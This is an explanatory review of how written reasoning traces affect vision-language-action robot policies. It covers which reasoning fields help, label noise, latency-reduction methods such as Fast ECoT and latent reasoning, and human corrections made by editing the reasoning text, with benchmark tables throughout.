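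The project page by Sun and colleagues shows the labels for one moment in a recording with the instruction to pick up clothes from a table and put them in a box. Pixel coordinates run from 0 to 1,000.

| Field | Label in the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pick up the clothes and put them in the box | Large VLM |
| Plan | Nine subtasks, covering two pieces of cloth | Large VLM |
| Subtask | "contact and lift first cloth" | Large VLM |
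| Reasoning | The gripper is open and nothing has moved yet, so the arm should go down and grasp | Large VLM |
| Bounding boxes | Box, table, tripod | Object detector |
| Movement | "move forward 3 cm, move left 5 cm, move down 3 cm", plus rotations | Recorded motion |
| Gripper position | (533, 388) | Recorded motion and camera geometry |
| Point trajectory | The gripper's next ten positions, from (527, 385) to (443, 402) | Recorded motion and camera geometry |

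The list of boxes leaves out the clothes, which are the objects the robot has to pick up.

To write the plans, Sun and colleagues first used a program to propose subtask boundaries wherever the gripper opened or closed, the arm stopped, or the arm began a different kind of motion. They then gave a 397-billion-parameter VLM the instruction, a selection of images and the proposed boundaries. The VLM wrote the goal, plan and subtasks once for the whole recording, so the plan doesn't change between frames. Unlike the language model that labeled ECoT's data, it had images to work from.

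The movement field summarizes the motion in the upcoming action chunk and leaves out components too small to matter. The program gets the gripper position by projecting it into the image with the camera's recorded calibration, whereas ECoT's pipeline estimated the camera matrix from detections. It projects the gripper's future positions the same way to produce the point trajectory.

Bounding boxes were the least reliable labels, because a detector can draw quite different boxes on two nearly identical frames. Sun and colleagues therefore labeled boxes only on some frames and omitted them where detection failed. They also discarded tiny or malformed boxes, as well as gripper positions that jumped between neighboring frames. They don't report how accurate the remaining labels are.

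### Testing one field at a time

To compare reasoning fields, Sun and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, on VLABench demonstrations with different fields in the trace. Like ECoT, the policy was autoregressive and wrote the chosen fields before the action tokens. They got the box and gripper labels by replaying the demonstrations in the simulator, so the labels were close to exact.

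They repeated the test with policies first trained on BridgeData V2 labeled with the same fields, with and without reasoning dropout, which here removes the whole trace from half of the training examples. The first row of the table gives the average success rate without reasoning, and the others give the change in percentage points.

| Fields in the trace | No pre-training | Bridge pre-training | Bridge pre-training with dropout |
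|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Point trajectory | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Bounding boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Subtask, movement and point trajectory | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
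| All eight | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Only two fields helped on their own, the movement description and the point trajectory. A program computes both from the recorded motion that the policy has to predict, so they are rough descriptions of that motion. "Move left 5 cm" greatly narrows down the action tokens, whereas "put the clothes in the box" is compatible with almost any movement. The benefit may come from predicting the motion roughly before predicting it precisely, which is a more modest ability than the word "reasoning" suggests. At run time, the policy still has to predict these fields from the image.

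With only three fields in its reasoning trace (subtask, movement and point trajectory), the policy came within a point of the version with all eight. After pre-training on Bridge, it did slightly better than the eight-field version.

The detailed results are oddly regular. Without reasoning, success rates on VLABench's five tracks range from 7.8% to 30.2%, yet adding all eight fields raised success by exactly 8.2 points on every track, and adding the goal lowered it by exactly 1.2 points on every track. The rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 trials per track. With that many trials, chance alone should make the changes differ by two or three points between tracks. This pattern makes the precise figures hard to trust fully, and Sun and colleagues don't comment on it.

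Another experiment in the same paper found a smaller benefit. Sun and colleagues trained nine VLMs on VLABench with and without the full trace, using dropout. Averaged over the five tracks, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 24.4% without the trace and 28.2% with it. The gain was 3.8 points rather than the 8.2 in the earlier experiment, mainly because the model scored higher without reasoning this time.

The effect of the trace also depended on the VLM. Policies built on the two weakest VLMs, as measured by general image-understanding tests, each scored about five points lower when they wrote a trace, while the policy built on the strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 12 points higher. Without reasoning, the strongest VLM made a slightly worse robot policy than the weakest. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning text lets a policy use the knowledge already in a good VLM. A weak VLM probably writes worse traces,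 and the mistakes in them then affect its actions.

### Label contamination

Pre-training on Bridge without reasoning raised success from 19.0% to 25.2%. The same pre-training raised success only from 18.3% to 19.6% when the reasoning trace consisted of gripper positions, and from 17.6% to 19.1% when the trace consisted of bounding boxes. Both kinds of label canceled most of the gain from the extra robot data.

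Sun and colleagues call this "CoT contamination" (CoT stands for chain of thought). If the labeled box shifts by 30 pixels between two consecutive frames that look almost the same, the network has to learn different outputs for them. Over more than a million samples, this pulls its internal representations in inconsistent directions. The VLABench labels came from the simulator and didn't have this problem, which fits with the gripper and box fields doing little harm until Bridge labels were added.

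Noise can't be the whole explanation. Point trajectories consist of the same kind of projected positions as the gripper field, yet they still helped after pre-training on Bridge, although by 1.4 points instead of 4.8. A label of where the arm should go next may be useful even if it is noisy. The gripper's current position is usually visible in the image, so a noisy label of it adds little.

Dropout reduced the loss caused by gripper positions from 5.6 points to 0.8, and the loss caused by boxes from 6.1 to 1.0. With dropout, the network also has to predict actions from examples without a trace, so it can't come to rely on the faulty text.

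### More data, worse results

Sun and colleagues pre-trained the autoregressive policy on a growing mixture of datasets, with all the fields and with dropout. The policy got worse as they added datasets beyond the first. The table gives averages over the four standard LIBERO suites and the five VLABench tracks.

| Pre-training data | LIBERO | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 28.1% |
| Bridge | 93.9% | 28.7% |
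| Bridge and Fractal | 93.1% | 27.7% |
| Bridge, Fractal and MolmoAct | 92.4% | 27.0% |
| Bridge, Fractal, MolmoAct and DROID | 91.4% | 25.0% |

ERVLA attributes the problem to the order of generation, which lets an error in one field spread to later fields and to the action. Each new dataset adds traces of different length and quality, which gives the policy more ways to make an error before it generates the action.

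This is plausible, but confirming it would require a control the experiment lacks, training on the same mixture of recordings without reasoning labels. The added datasets come from other robots and cameras and might have lowered success on these benchmarks even without the text. ERVLA improved with more data, so the recordings don't harm every policy. But ERVLA also produces actions differently, so its improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

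### How ERVLA produces an action

ERVLA combines the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B with an action head that, like π0's, generates continuous action chunks by flow matching. The VLM processes the images, the instruction and, in half of the training examples, a reasoning trace. A marker in the prompt indicates whether a trace follows. Extra tokens come after the instruction and any trace, and the VLM uses them to predict five candidate action chunks and a score for each.

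If d(n) is the average absolute difference between candidate n and the demonstrated chunk, and r(n) is the predicted score, the two losses for this branch are

L_candidates = min over n of d(n)

L_scores = Σ (r(n) − d(n))²

The first loss corrects only the candidate closest to the demonstration. Suppose some demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and others on the right. A single prediction would tend toward the average, which leads straight into the cup, but five candidates can cover both routes. The second loss teaches the VLM to estimate how far off each candidate is. Sun and colleagues train the whole network on a weighted sum of these two losses, the loss for the reasoning text, and the flow-matching loss.

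The robot follows the action head's output and never carries out the candidates. The head can read the VLM's stored internal vectors for the images, instruction and trace, but not those for the extra tokens. Sun and colleagues call this restriction "knowledge truncation". It prevents the head from learning to copy the candidates instead of using what the VLM has encoded about the scene. It also means that the candidates can improve the robot's movement only by changing the VLM during training. The same is true of the reasoning labels when ERVLA runs without a trace, which is how Sun and colleagues normally test it.

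### Results against π0.5

On LIBERO-Plus, which varies the LIBERO tasks, ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of trials and π0.5 in 85.5%. Neither had trained on the variations, and both beat the 80.03% reported in *RoboSeed*. ERVLA's lead came mostly from trials with changed camera viewpoints (77.2% against 71.7%) or image noise (92.3% against 86.4%). π0.5 did slightly better when the lighting, background, object layout or starting pose changed.

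The gap was wider on VLABench, at 53.2% against 48.1%. ERVLA did much better when the request was embedded in conversation (58.0% against 48.2%) and when the objects belonged to new categories (47.0% against 38.2%). The two scored almost the same (44.0% and 43.9%) on the track for common sense, which is one of the things people hope reasoning will improve. On that track, a robot might have to find the flower associated with admiration.

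These comparisons involve two complete systems with different training data, so they don't measure what the reasoning labels contributed. For that, Sun and colleagues removed parts of ERVLA:

| Version | LIBERO-Plus | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| Full ERVLA | 86.9% | 53.2% |
| Action head can also read the extra tokens | 84.7% | 47.2% |
| No candidates, and the action head's errors don't change the VLM | 76.5% | 42.6% |
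| No reasoning labels | 70.8% | 40.9% |
| No candidates | 61.9% | 39.2% |

Training without reasoning labels lowered ERVLA's score by 16 points on LIBERO-Plus and 12 on VLABench. ERVLA writes no text in these tests, so the drop strongly supports the value of reasoning text as a training signal. The drop was smallest on the common-sense track, at about five points, and largest on the familiar tasks, at 17.

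Removing the candidates lowered scores even more, by 25 points on LIBERO-Plus and 14 on VLABench, although they have nothing to do with language. But the size of that drop depends on the rest of the design. Without the candidates, the action head's errors seem to damage the VLM as they pass back through it in training. When Sun and colleagues blocked these errors from changing the VLM, success on LIBERO-Plus recovered to 76.5%, higher than in the version without reasoning labels. The candidates may matter so much partly because they solve a problem that ERVLA's end-to-end training creates.

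### On a real robot

Sun and colleagues then trained several policies on the same ten hours of real demonstrations, in which a robot put things in drawers and cleared a table. They tested each policy on 20 tasks, attempting each task five times. The older ECoT did worst, which they attribute to slow generation and errors in its text.

ERVLA's largest gains over π0.5 were on indirect instructions and long tasks. On indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", ERVLA succeeded 42% of the time and π0.5 31%. On tasks with several objects and steps, ERVLA's progress score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, was 55, compared with 38 for π0.5. The two did about equally well on simple instructions that named the object, at 96% and 97%.

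The 11-point gap on indirect instructions is weak evidence because each group had only 25 attempts across five tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. The percentages also don't fit 25 attempts, since each success rate would have to be a multiple of 4%. Either the number of attempts or the scoring method must have differed from the description.

ERVLA can also write out its reasoning before acting, or refresh it only occasionally, but the appendix describing these modes gives no results for them. Sun and colleagues argue that a policy should learn from reasoning during training instead of writing it at run time. Their evidence is that the autoregressive policies did badly, but those policies also lacked ERVLA's action head. Comparing ERVLA with and without written reasoning would be a fairer test. When Chen and colleagues made this comparison with ECoT on a real arm, writing the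 reasoning raised success by 17 points.

### Letting a policy select its own reasoning

Training a separate policy for every set of fields takes a lot of compute, since eight fields allow 255 traces. Ganai and colleagues presented a method that takes less compute, R&B-EnCoRe, at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. It uses a policy's own predictions to select a trace for each demonstration.

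They begin with traces of seven fields, much like ECoT's, and make many shorter versions by dropping each field at random. They then train one network on two tasks. In one, it receives the image and instruction C and outputs a trace Z followed by the action A. In the other, it also receives the demonstrated action and outputs a trace that explains it in hindsight. Let p and q be the probabilities it assigns in the two tasks. The network next writes several hindsight traces for each demonstration, and each trace gets the weight

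w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A) = p(A | C, Z) · p(Z | C) / q(Z | C, A)

The factor p(A | C, Z) is high if the trace makes the demonstrated action easy to predict. The remaining ratio is low if the network would generate the trace only when given the action, because a robot has to reason before it has that information. Software samples one trace with probability proportional to its weight. If a trace with only a movement phrase had a weight of 0.3 and one that also listed every object had a weight of 0.1, the software would pick the shorter one three times as often. A new policy then trains on the selected traces.

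Ganai and colleagues show how the weights affect each field. With many candidate traces, and averaged over the demonstrations,

log-odds of keeping a field = log((1 − d)/d) + ΔI

where d is the probability of dropping the field at the start, and ΔI measures how much closer the field brings the predicted actions to the demonstrated ones. In the LIBERO-90 test d was 0.2, so a field with no effect would stay in 80% of the traces. The list of visible objects ended up in only 20%, which means that it made the actions harder to predict. Movement phrases, gripper positions and subtasks survived most often, while the sentences explaining the movement and subtask did so less often.

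The formula also implies that a field that neither helps nor hurts keeps its starting frequency, so selection won't remove harmless filler. When Ganai and colleagues added subjective descriptions of the weather to traces for walking and wheeled robots, with d at 0.5, the descriptions stayed in 36.7% of the selected traces.

They compared the selected traces with full traces, random selections of fields and no reasoning:

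| Test | No reasoning | All fields | Random fields | Selected fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90, success | 75.9% | 78.6% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| Real WidowX arm, success | 53% | 63% | 62% | 80% |
| Driving, collision rate | 0.49% | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.30% |
| Driving, average path error | 0.72 m | 0.73 m | 0.72 m | 0.68 m |

On LIBERO-90, the selected traces' small lead over full traces could be chance, but they used 129 tokens instead of 257. The clearest result is from the real arm, where the policies acted without writing any text and each had 117 trials. Random fields did no better than all fields there, so the 17-point gain came from choosing the right text, not just from using less of it. In a navigation test with drawn paths for four kinds of robot and vehicle, selection raised the score from 19.6 to 39.4, on a scale where 100 matches an expert's path and 0 is a straight line.

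Object lists also look more helpful here than in Sun and colleagues' field test, provided they are selective. When the reasoning trace contained only objects, listing all of them left success on LIBERO-90 at 76.1%, about the same as with no reasoning, while listing a selection raised it to 80.3%. Naming the ketchup and the drawer seems to help, but adding the plate and bowl next to them seems to undo the benefit.

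Ganai and colleagues also tested the WidowX policies with reasoning turned on. The policies trained on full and selected traces performed about equally well on familiar tasks, but the full-trace policy's success fell by 31% among unfamiliar distracting objects. That policy took more than five seconds per step, while the selected-trace policy took about three. Because of the delay, objects often slipped out of the gripper while the arm waited for the next action.

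Both groups found that short descriptions of movement are among the most useful fields. They agree partly because R&B-EnCoRe rewards whatever predicts the demonstrated action, and a program derived the movement phrases from that action. The method does not reward a trace for being true or coherent. In one trace from the policy trained on selected reasoning, the explanation is that the robot needs to stop moving, but the next line gives the movement as "move right".

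## Fast ECoT and its alternatives: reducing the delay that reasoning adds

Most of the delay that made objects slip from the gripper in Ganai and colleagues' tests comes from generating tokens. The network has to run once for every token, and according to Zawalski and colleagues, OpenVLA generates seven tokens per step while ECoT generates about 350.

In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured about 5.0 seconds per ECoT step on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Spread over 350 tokens, that is roughly 14 milliseconds per token. At this rate, an arm moving at an assumed 10 centimeters per second would travel 1 centimeter in the 0.1 seconds needed to generate seven tokens, and 49 centimeters in the 4.9 seconds needed for 350.

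ECoT's arm avoids this by making a small movement and then waiting for the next action, which slows the task down. A ten-second demonstration recorded at BridgeData's 5 Hz has 50 steps, which would take about four minutes at 4.9 seconds each. If a cup tips over or a person reaches in during a wait, the policy can't respond until it has finished generating its reasoning about the previous image.

### Measured control frequencies

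Chen and colleagues measured ECoT's control frequency when they developed ECoT-Lite:

| Policy | Graphics card | Control frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | H100, compiled | 1–1.2 Hz |
| Full reasoning | RTX 4090, not compiled | 0.3–0.5 Hz |
| No reasoning | RTX 4090, not compiled | 3–4 Hz |

On the same GPU, reasoning makes the policy about eight to ten times slower. The slowdown is smaller than the 50-fold increase in tokens because processing the image and instruction takes the same time with or without reasoning.

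The threefold speed-up that Chen and colleagues report for ECoT-Lite compares the top and bottom rows, so the reasoning policy runs on much better hardware, the H100 data-center card. Compiling the model for the H100 helps mostly by allowing 8-bit arithmetic, which their software didn't support on the 4090. Compiling hardly speeds up policies without reasoning.

Measurements of ECoT also vary a lot. Chen and colleagues' figures for the 4090 imply 2 to 3.3 seconds per step, Duan and colleagues measured 5.0 seconds in simulation and 5.6 on a real robot, and *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) reports 8.4 seconds on BridgeData V2. *VisualThink-VLA* replaces the text with a compact set of visual tokens and takes 0.37 seconds per step. That is 22.8 times faster than its own ECoT baseline but only about five to nine times faster than ECoT as Chen and colleagues ran it. The absolute times are therefore more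 useful than the speed-up factors, though they too depend on the hardware.

Delay is the time from a camera image to the action computed from it, while throughput is the control frequency. If a policy finishes computing one action before starting the next, a delay of 5 seconds means a throughput of 0.2 Hz. A policy that outputs many actions at once can have a high throughput and still be slow to react.

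### Keeping part of the old trace

Leaving the text out at run time, as in ECoT-Lite, removes the delay but also lowered success on the real WidowX. In the original ECoT work, Zawalski and colleagues instead tried reusing the plan and other high-level text for several steps. This saves time because a transformer can process 100 existing tokens in one pass but needs 100 passes to generate them.

In the "5-step" version, the policy rewrites the high-level reasoning only every fifth step and generates the rest at every step. In the asynchronous version, one copy of the policy keeps updating the high-level reasoning while another uses the latest text to generate the low-level fields and the action. Running two copies doubles the computation.

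| Version | Success | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace at every step | 63% | – |
| High-level text fixed for five steps | 72% | 24% |
| Asynchronous | 65% | 40% |

The success rates come from only 25 trials over three tasks, so a nine-point lead amounts to about two successes. A sample this small does not show that an older plan is better, and it could easily miss some harm. Zawalski and colleagues still chose the five-step version for their main comparison with OpenVLA, so ECoT scored its 66% and 64% there with high-level text that was up to four steps old.

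The speed-ups are small because the plan is not the longest part of the trace. Duan and colleagues found that the list of objects and boxes can exceed 120 tokens. Zawalski and colleagues trained a version that generates the boxes right after the plan, so that both could be kept fixed. This made ECoT 30 to 50% faster, but success fell from 69% to 60% over 106 trials per policy. The drop could be chance, and it may also have been affected by this version's extra task of predicting the gripper's next four positions. But old boxes could also mislead the policy, because once the arm picks up a mushroom, the mushroom's old box marks an empty patch of table.

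### How Fast ECoT generates the fields in parallel

Duan and colleagues measured how much of the trace changes from one step to the next in 1,110 Bridge recordings. On average, only 8.4% of the plan changed. The list of visible objects changed much more, partly because the same object has different names at different times in ECoT's labels.

Fast ECoT uses this stability to remove the wait between fields. Where ECoT conditions each field on the earlier fields of the same step, Fast ECoT uses those of the previous step. If rᵢ(t) is field i at step t, and c(t) is the image and instruction, Fast ECoT samples

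rᵢ(t) from π( · | c(t), r₁(t−1), …, rᵢ₋₁(t−1))

Since the software already has the whole previous trace, it can start generating every field and the action at once. The delay then depends on the length of the longest field rather than the total length of all the fields. With 350 tokens in total and 120 in the longest field, the delay could shrink by a factor of about 2.9 at most, and Duan and colleagues measured 2.3. They also use a scheduling method that refills a slot on the graphics card as soon as a short field is finished, because the fields differ so much in length. None of this requires retraining the policy.

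In the asynchronous version, the policy returns the action as soon as its tokens, about seven of them, are ready, so the arm can move before the longest field is finished. The policy generates the remaining text in the background.

Duan and colleagues tested both versions in LIBERO, with 400 trials per method, and on a real Franka arm, with 180. They also tested a quantized ECoT, which stores the network's parameters at lower precision.

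| Method | LIBERO success | Time per step | Real-robot success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 70.3% | 5.0 s | 64.0% | 5.6 s |
| ECoT, 5-step | 66.5% | 3.5 s | 47.8% | 4.3 s |
| ECoT, asynchronous | 71.0% | 3.7 s | 62.8% | 4.2 s |
| ECoT, quantized | 75.3% | 2.2 s | 62.2% | 2.4 s |
| Fast ECoT | 80.0% | 2.2 s | 63.3% | 2.5 s |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 77.5% | 0.7 s | 70.0% | 0.7 s |

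The 5-step version, which had looked best in Zawalski and colleagues' 25 trials, lost 16 points on the real robot here. This test used seven times as many trials, and the drop is too large to be due to chance, so keeping a plan fixed evidently can hurt performance.

Fast ECoT's gain of almost ten points in LIBERO is also too large to be chance, but speed can't explain it, because the simulation pauses until the policy outputs an action. Most of the gain comes from the Long suite, where success rose from 45% to 69%. Duan and colleagues suggest that including the previous step's reasoning smooths out inconsistencies over time. It may also give Fast ECoT a short memory of what it was doing, which ECoT lacks. On the real robot, where speed does matter, the asynchronous version's six-point lead over ECoT could be chance.

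Quantization alone made ECoT about as fast as synchronous Fast ECoT without changing how it reasons. Fast ECoT needs asynchronous scheduling to bring its average time per step below a second. On the real robot, that time averages 0.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, so some steps take well over a second.

The drawback is that a change of plan reaches the action late. Suppose the gripper closes on the mushroom just before step 10. At step 10 the SUBTASK field changes to "move the mushroom over the pot", but the policy generates MOVE and the action at the same time, so both still condition on the old subtask. At step 11 MOVE changes to "move left and up", while the action conditions on the new subtask and the old movement. The action does not condition on a fully updated trace until step 12. The policy uses the current image to generate every field and the action, so it can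 partly correct for this delay, but only by relying less on its text.

Duan and colleagues found signs that the asynchronous version of Fast ECoT depends less on its reasoning. They cut the trace off after each field, made the policy output an action immediately, and measured how far this action was from the one it chose after the full trace. A larger distance means that the missing text mattered more. The distances for Fast ECoT were mostly similar to ECoT's, but those for the asynchronous version were generally smaller. In all versions, the distance was notably small when the policy had no reasoning at all. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the policy's origin in OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning.

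### Action chunks and late changes of plan

Even at 0.7 seconds per step, Fast ECoT produces only about 1.4 actions per second, because it outputs one action at a time. Duan and colleagues left action chunks, which are sequences of actions output together, out of their comparison because adding them requires retraining the policy. An arm running at 50 Hz takes one second to execute a chunk of 50 actions, and the policy can generate its reasoning text during that time.

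How much delay this hides depends on whether the action has to wait for the text. Lu and colleagues divide the time into three parts: T_action for processing the images and producing a chunk, T_reason for writing the text, and T_exec for carrying out the part of the chunk that the robot uses before the next one. If the action conditions on the current text, the delay is T_action + T_reason, however long the chunk is. In TacitVLA the action doesn't use the current text, and the policy writes it while the arm is moving. The delay is then

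T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

Suppose a policy takes 0.1 seconds to generate an action and 0.4 to generate the reasoning text, and the movement takes 0.5. If the policy generates the text during the movement, the delay is 0.1 seconds instead of 0.5. If the text takes 0.8 seconds, the robot has to wait another 0.3.

Lu and colleagues found that writing the reasoning text took 53% to 70% of the time per chunk on LIBERO and in driving. TacitVLA doesn't need to write text on those tasks, and its delay was up to 3.4 times lower than in the version that reasons first. On the memory tasks, where it writes a list of past subtasks during the movement, the delay was up to 1.7 times lower. The list is as up to date as before, but its newest entry had no influence on the current movement.

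A policy whose actions do depend on the text can also compute the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. The arm then never pauses, but it can be slow to react. Suppose each chunk lasts one second, the policy takes a picture at the start of each chunk, and it needs 0.9 seconds to write the text and compute the next chunk. Someone moves the cup 0.1 seconds after a picture. The policy is already computing the next chunk from that picture, so the arm reaches for the cup's old position during that chunk too. The first chunk based on the new position starts 1.9 seconds after the cup moved.

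Without generating the text, the policy might need only 0.1 seconds to compute the next chunk, so it could take its picture just before the current one runs out. The arm would then react 0.9 seconds after the cup moved. The robot receives 50 actions per second in both cases, so throughput is the same even though the reaction times differ. Replacing a chunk before it is finished shortens the reaction time only if the policy can compute a new one quickly.

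### Reasoning only at certain moments

Fast ECoT still updates all of its text at every step, which *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) calls wasteful for trivial tasks. That paper's method leaves the VLA unchanged and uses a separate estimate of the situation's complexity to decide whether the robot should reason.

*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy itself to decide when to reason. At each decision point, the model, an extended π0, first outputs one of two special tokens to begin either reasoning or acting. If it reasons, it writes a new text that replaces the old one. If it acts, it outputs an action chunk conditioned on the latest text, however old that is. It also receives the images from the last time it reasoned, which helps it detect what has changed since.

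The text contains a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of what the robot has done so far, and the next step. In the training data, a new text is needed when the robot finishes a subtask or makes an error, or when a person intervenes. To find the moments when a subtask ends, Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 the list of subtasks and 32 frames from each recording. During such a moment, the correct token is the one for reasoning until the model has updated the text. At all other times, it is the one for acting.

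In 20 trials each of scrambling eggs with tomato, cooking hotpot and mixing cocktails, OneTwoVLA succeeded 87% of the time overall. π0 trained on the same demonstrations succeeded 57% of the time, and a two-model system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the commands at fixed intervals succeeded 63% of the time. In the egg task, OneTwoVLA took about as long as π0, which doesn't reason, because it wrote text only a few times.

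In the egg task, the oil bottle sometimes slipped from the gripper. OneTwoVLA could stop, write that it needed a firmer grip, and try again. In the two-model system, Gemini's warning arrived only after the arm had reached the pouring position, when recovery was already difficult. Overall, OneTwoVLA recovered from 8 of 10 errors, the two-model system from 7 of 12, and π0 from 8 of 14. These counts are small, so the differences could be due to chance.

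The comparison doesn't isolate the value of choosing when to reason, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was slow but also hadn't been trained on these tasks. It sometimes gave commands the robot couldn't carry out, such as adding green onion when there was none. A cleaner test would compare OneTwoVLA with a version forced to reason before every chunk. The reasoning text itself did help. When the instruction described one of four objects on a table by its position, features or use, OneTwoVLA picked up the right one in 78% of 40 trials, compared with 5% for π0. With varied household objects in new rooms, OneTwoVLA's success rate was 8%, rising to 73% after additional training on 16,000 synthetic images with instructions and reasoning.

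The weak point of this design is a missed trigger. If the bottle slips and the model outputs the token for acting, it keeps following a text in which the gripper still holds the bottle, and may go on to pour from an empty gripper. People who checked the automatic labels for the egg task judged 81.5% of the reasoning moments correct. Lin and colleagues also chose the types of trigger by hand, and suggest that reinforcement learning could find better ones. The robot stands still for two to three seconds whenever the model reasons, which hardly matters between adding two ingredients but is a problem when something is falling.

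### Compressing the text into a few vectors

ThinkAct, a 2025 policy trained by reinforcement learning, writes long explanations before acting, which takes 5.7 to 7.5 seconds depending on model size. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaces this text of about 250 tokens with six latent vectors. The model still generates the vectors one after another, but without converting them into words. It also processes five further tokens in parallel, each of which gives a point on the path the gripper should follow in the image. A separate action model then produces the movement from the internal vectors for these five tokens.

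There are no labels for what a latent vector should contain, so Huang and colleagues used text to train them. A teacher model writes several explanations for the same example and receives a reward for each, based partly on how good the resulting path is. The best explanation is τ⁺ and the worst is τ⁻. A small language model, the "verbalizer", receives the six vectors z and assigns a probability to each explanation. The loss is

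L = −log σ( β [ log p(τ⁺ | z)/p₀(τ⁺) − log p(τ⁻ | z)/p₀(τ⁻) ] )

where p₀ is the probability the verbalizer assigns without the vectors, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the vectors make the good explanation more likely and the bad one less likely, so they have to carry information that separates the two. Two other losses train the model to match the teacher's internal representation of the path and to predict the path's points.

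| Model | Time per decision | LIBERO | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkAct, 7 billion parameters | 7.5 s | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| ThinkAct, 3 billion parameters | 5.7 s | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Fast-ThinkAct, 3 billion parameters | 0.8 s | 89.7% | 68.7% |

Huang and colleagues' headline figure of 89.3% less delay is relative to the larger ThinkAct model. Compared with the ThinkAct model of the same size, the delay is 86% lower, a factor of seven. Each decision still takes 0.8 seconds but produces a whole chunk of actions.

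Compression didn't lower the success rate in these tests. Fast-ThinkAct averaged 68.2% across LIBERO, SimplerEnv and a two-armed benchmark, while a version using the teacher's full text averaged 67.2%. A version with neither the teacher's training nor any written reasoning averaged 64.7%, so the reasoning added about 3.5 points in total. Using 30 or 100 vectors gave worse results than using six.

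The drawback of this design is that text is no longer part of the computation. The verbalizer can turn the vectors back into sentences, but the robot runs without it, and nothing it writes reaches the action model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and point out that these can't affect the robot's actions. For the same reason, a person can't correct the robot by editing them. If the verbalizer wrote that the gripper was holding a glass firmly while the glass was slipping, the error could be in the vectors or only in the translation, and a reader couldn't tell which from the sentence.

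*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) describes a similar method, in which training starts with written and visual reasoning and gradually replaces both with internal vectors. It reports up to 90% less delay than written reasoning.

### Coarse motions in place of words

When Sun and colleagues tested reasoning fields one at a time, only the two that described the upcoming motion helped. *ACoT-VLA* (2026) goes further by reasoning about motion without text. A 300-million-parameter network added to π0.5 first generates a rough draft of the movement by flow matching. The draft has 15 actions, one for every second time step, so it covers 30 steps. The action head then uses the draft as a guide to produce the next ten actions in detail. A second, much smaller module extracts hints about the movement from the VLM's internal vectors.

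The additions raise the delay from 91 to 112 milliseconds, and nearly all of the increase comes from the draft. Generating the draft is still much faster than generating text because the network produces all 15 actions together, refining them over a few passes.

On the standard LIBERO suites, success rose from 96.9% to 98.5%. On LIBERO-Plus, after training on the variations, it rose from 75.7% to 84.1%. Doubling the size of π0.5's action head left the score at about 75%, so a larger network doesn't explain the gain. But the baseline in that test was weak. Its language model was frozen during training, and it scored ten points below the publicly released π0.5, which had never trained on the variations. When neither policy had trained on them, the full ACoT-VLA scored 86.6%, only slightly above the released π0.5's 85.7%. On real robots, ACoT-VLA succeeded in 66.7% of trials and π0.5 in 61.0%,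 but with roughly a hundred trials each, the difference could be due to chance.

The action head may also rely too much on the draft, because the drafts it sees in training are rough paths taken from human demonstrations and are always good. It encounters the network's own drafts only at run time.

A draft made of movements can't record that a banana is food or that the robot has already closed the drawer. A person could plot the draft to see where the arm is about to go. If the instruction were to put the edible object in the bowl and the draft led to the sponge, the plot would reveal the error before the arm moved. But it wouldn't show whether the policy had misclassified the sponge as food or failed to use the word "edible", and the person would have no written reasoning to correct.

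## Changing the reasoning text to correct a robot, and whether its actions follow

If a policy's written reasoning refers to the wrong object, a person could in principle fix the error by replacing one word, without taking over the controls or recording new demonstrations. This works only if the robot's action follows the edited text, so experiments in which people edit the text also test whether the text causally affects the action.

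### One interruption in ECoT

Zawalski and colleagues tried such corrections on three of ECoT's hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up something that isn't yellow. Without help, ECoT succeeded in 32% of trials. In the correction trials, a person could interrupt each run once with a remark, such as that the screwdriver was in the back right corner or that the robot should release the mushroom now. ChatGPT received the task, the current trace and the remark, and wrote a new trace. The policy then acted on this trace for five steps instead of writing its own. Success rose to 80%.

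Two policies without reasoning traces, OpenVLA and a larger relative of RT-2, also got one remark per run. ChatGPT worked it into their instruction, and they improved less than ECoT. They received the same kind of help as ECoT, but in a form less familiar from training. ECoT had processed millions of movement phrases in training, right before the matching actions. OpenVLA's training instructions name tasks and rarely mention that a cup is tall or that the gripper should open immediately. A cleaner comparison would put the same remark into ECoT's instruction and let it write its own trace.

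The 48 points are weak evidence of how well ECoT reasons, because the person contributes a lot. They notice that the run is going wrong, know where the screwdriver is, and choose when to step in. They can also specify the movement itself. In four of the five sample corrections in ChatGPT's prompt, the person gives a direction or a gripper command, such as "go right" or "close".

They are still good evidence that the text affects the arm, because the person's information could reach the arm only through the trace. It's less clear which part of the trace matters. The format ChatGPT had to follow ends with the MOVE field, which is nearly an action in words. If most of the benefit came from that field, the person was in effect steering the arm in English, and changing "hammer" to "screwdriver" earlier in the trace might have done little. Zawalski and colleagues didn't edit one field at a time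 or report success by type of remark.

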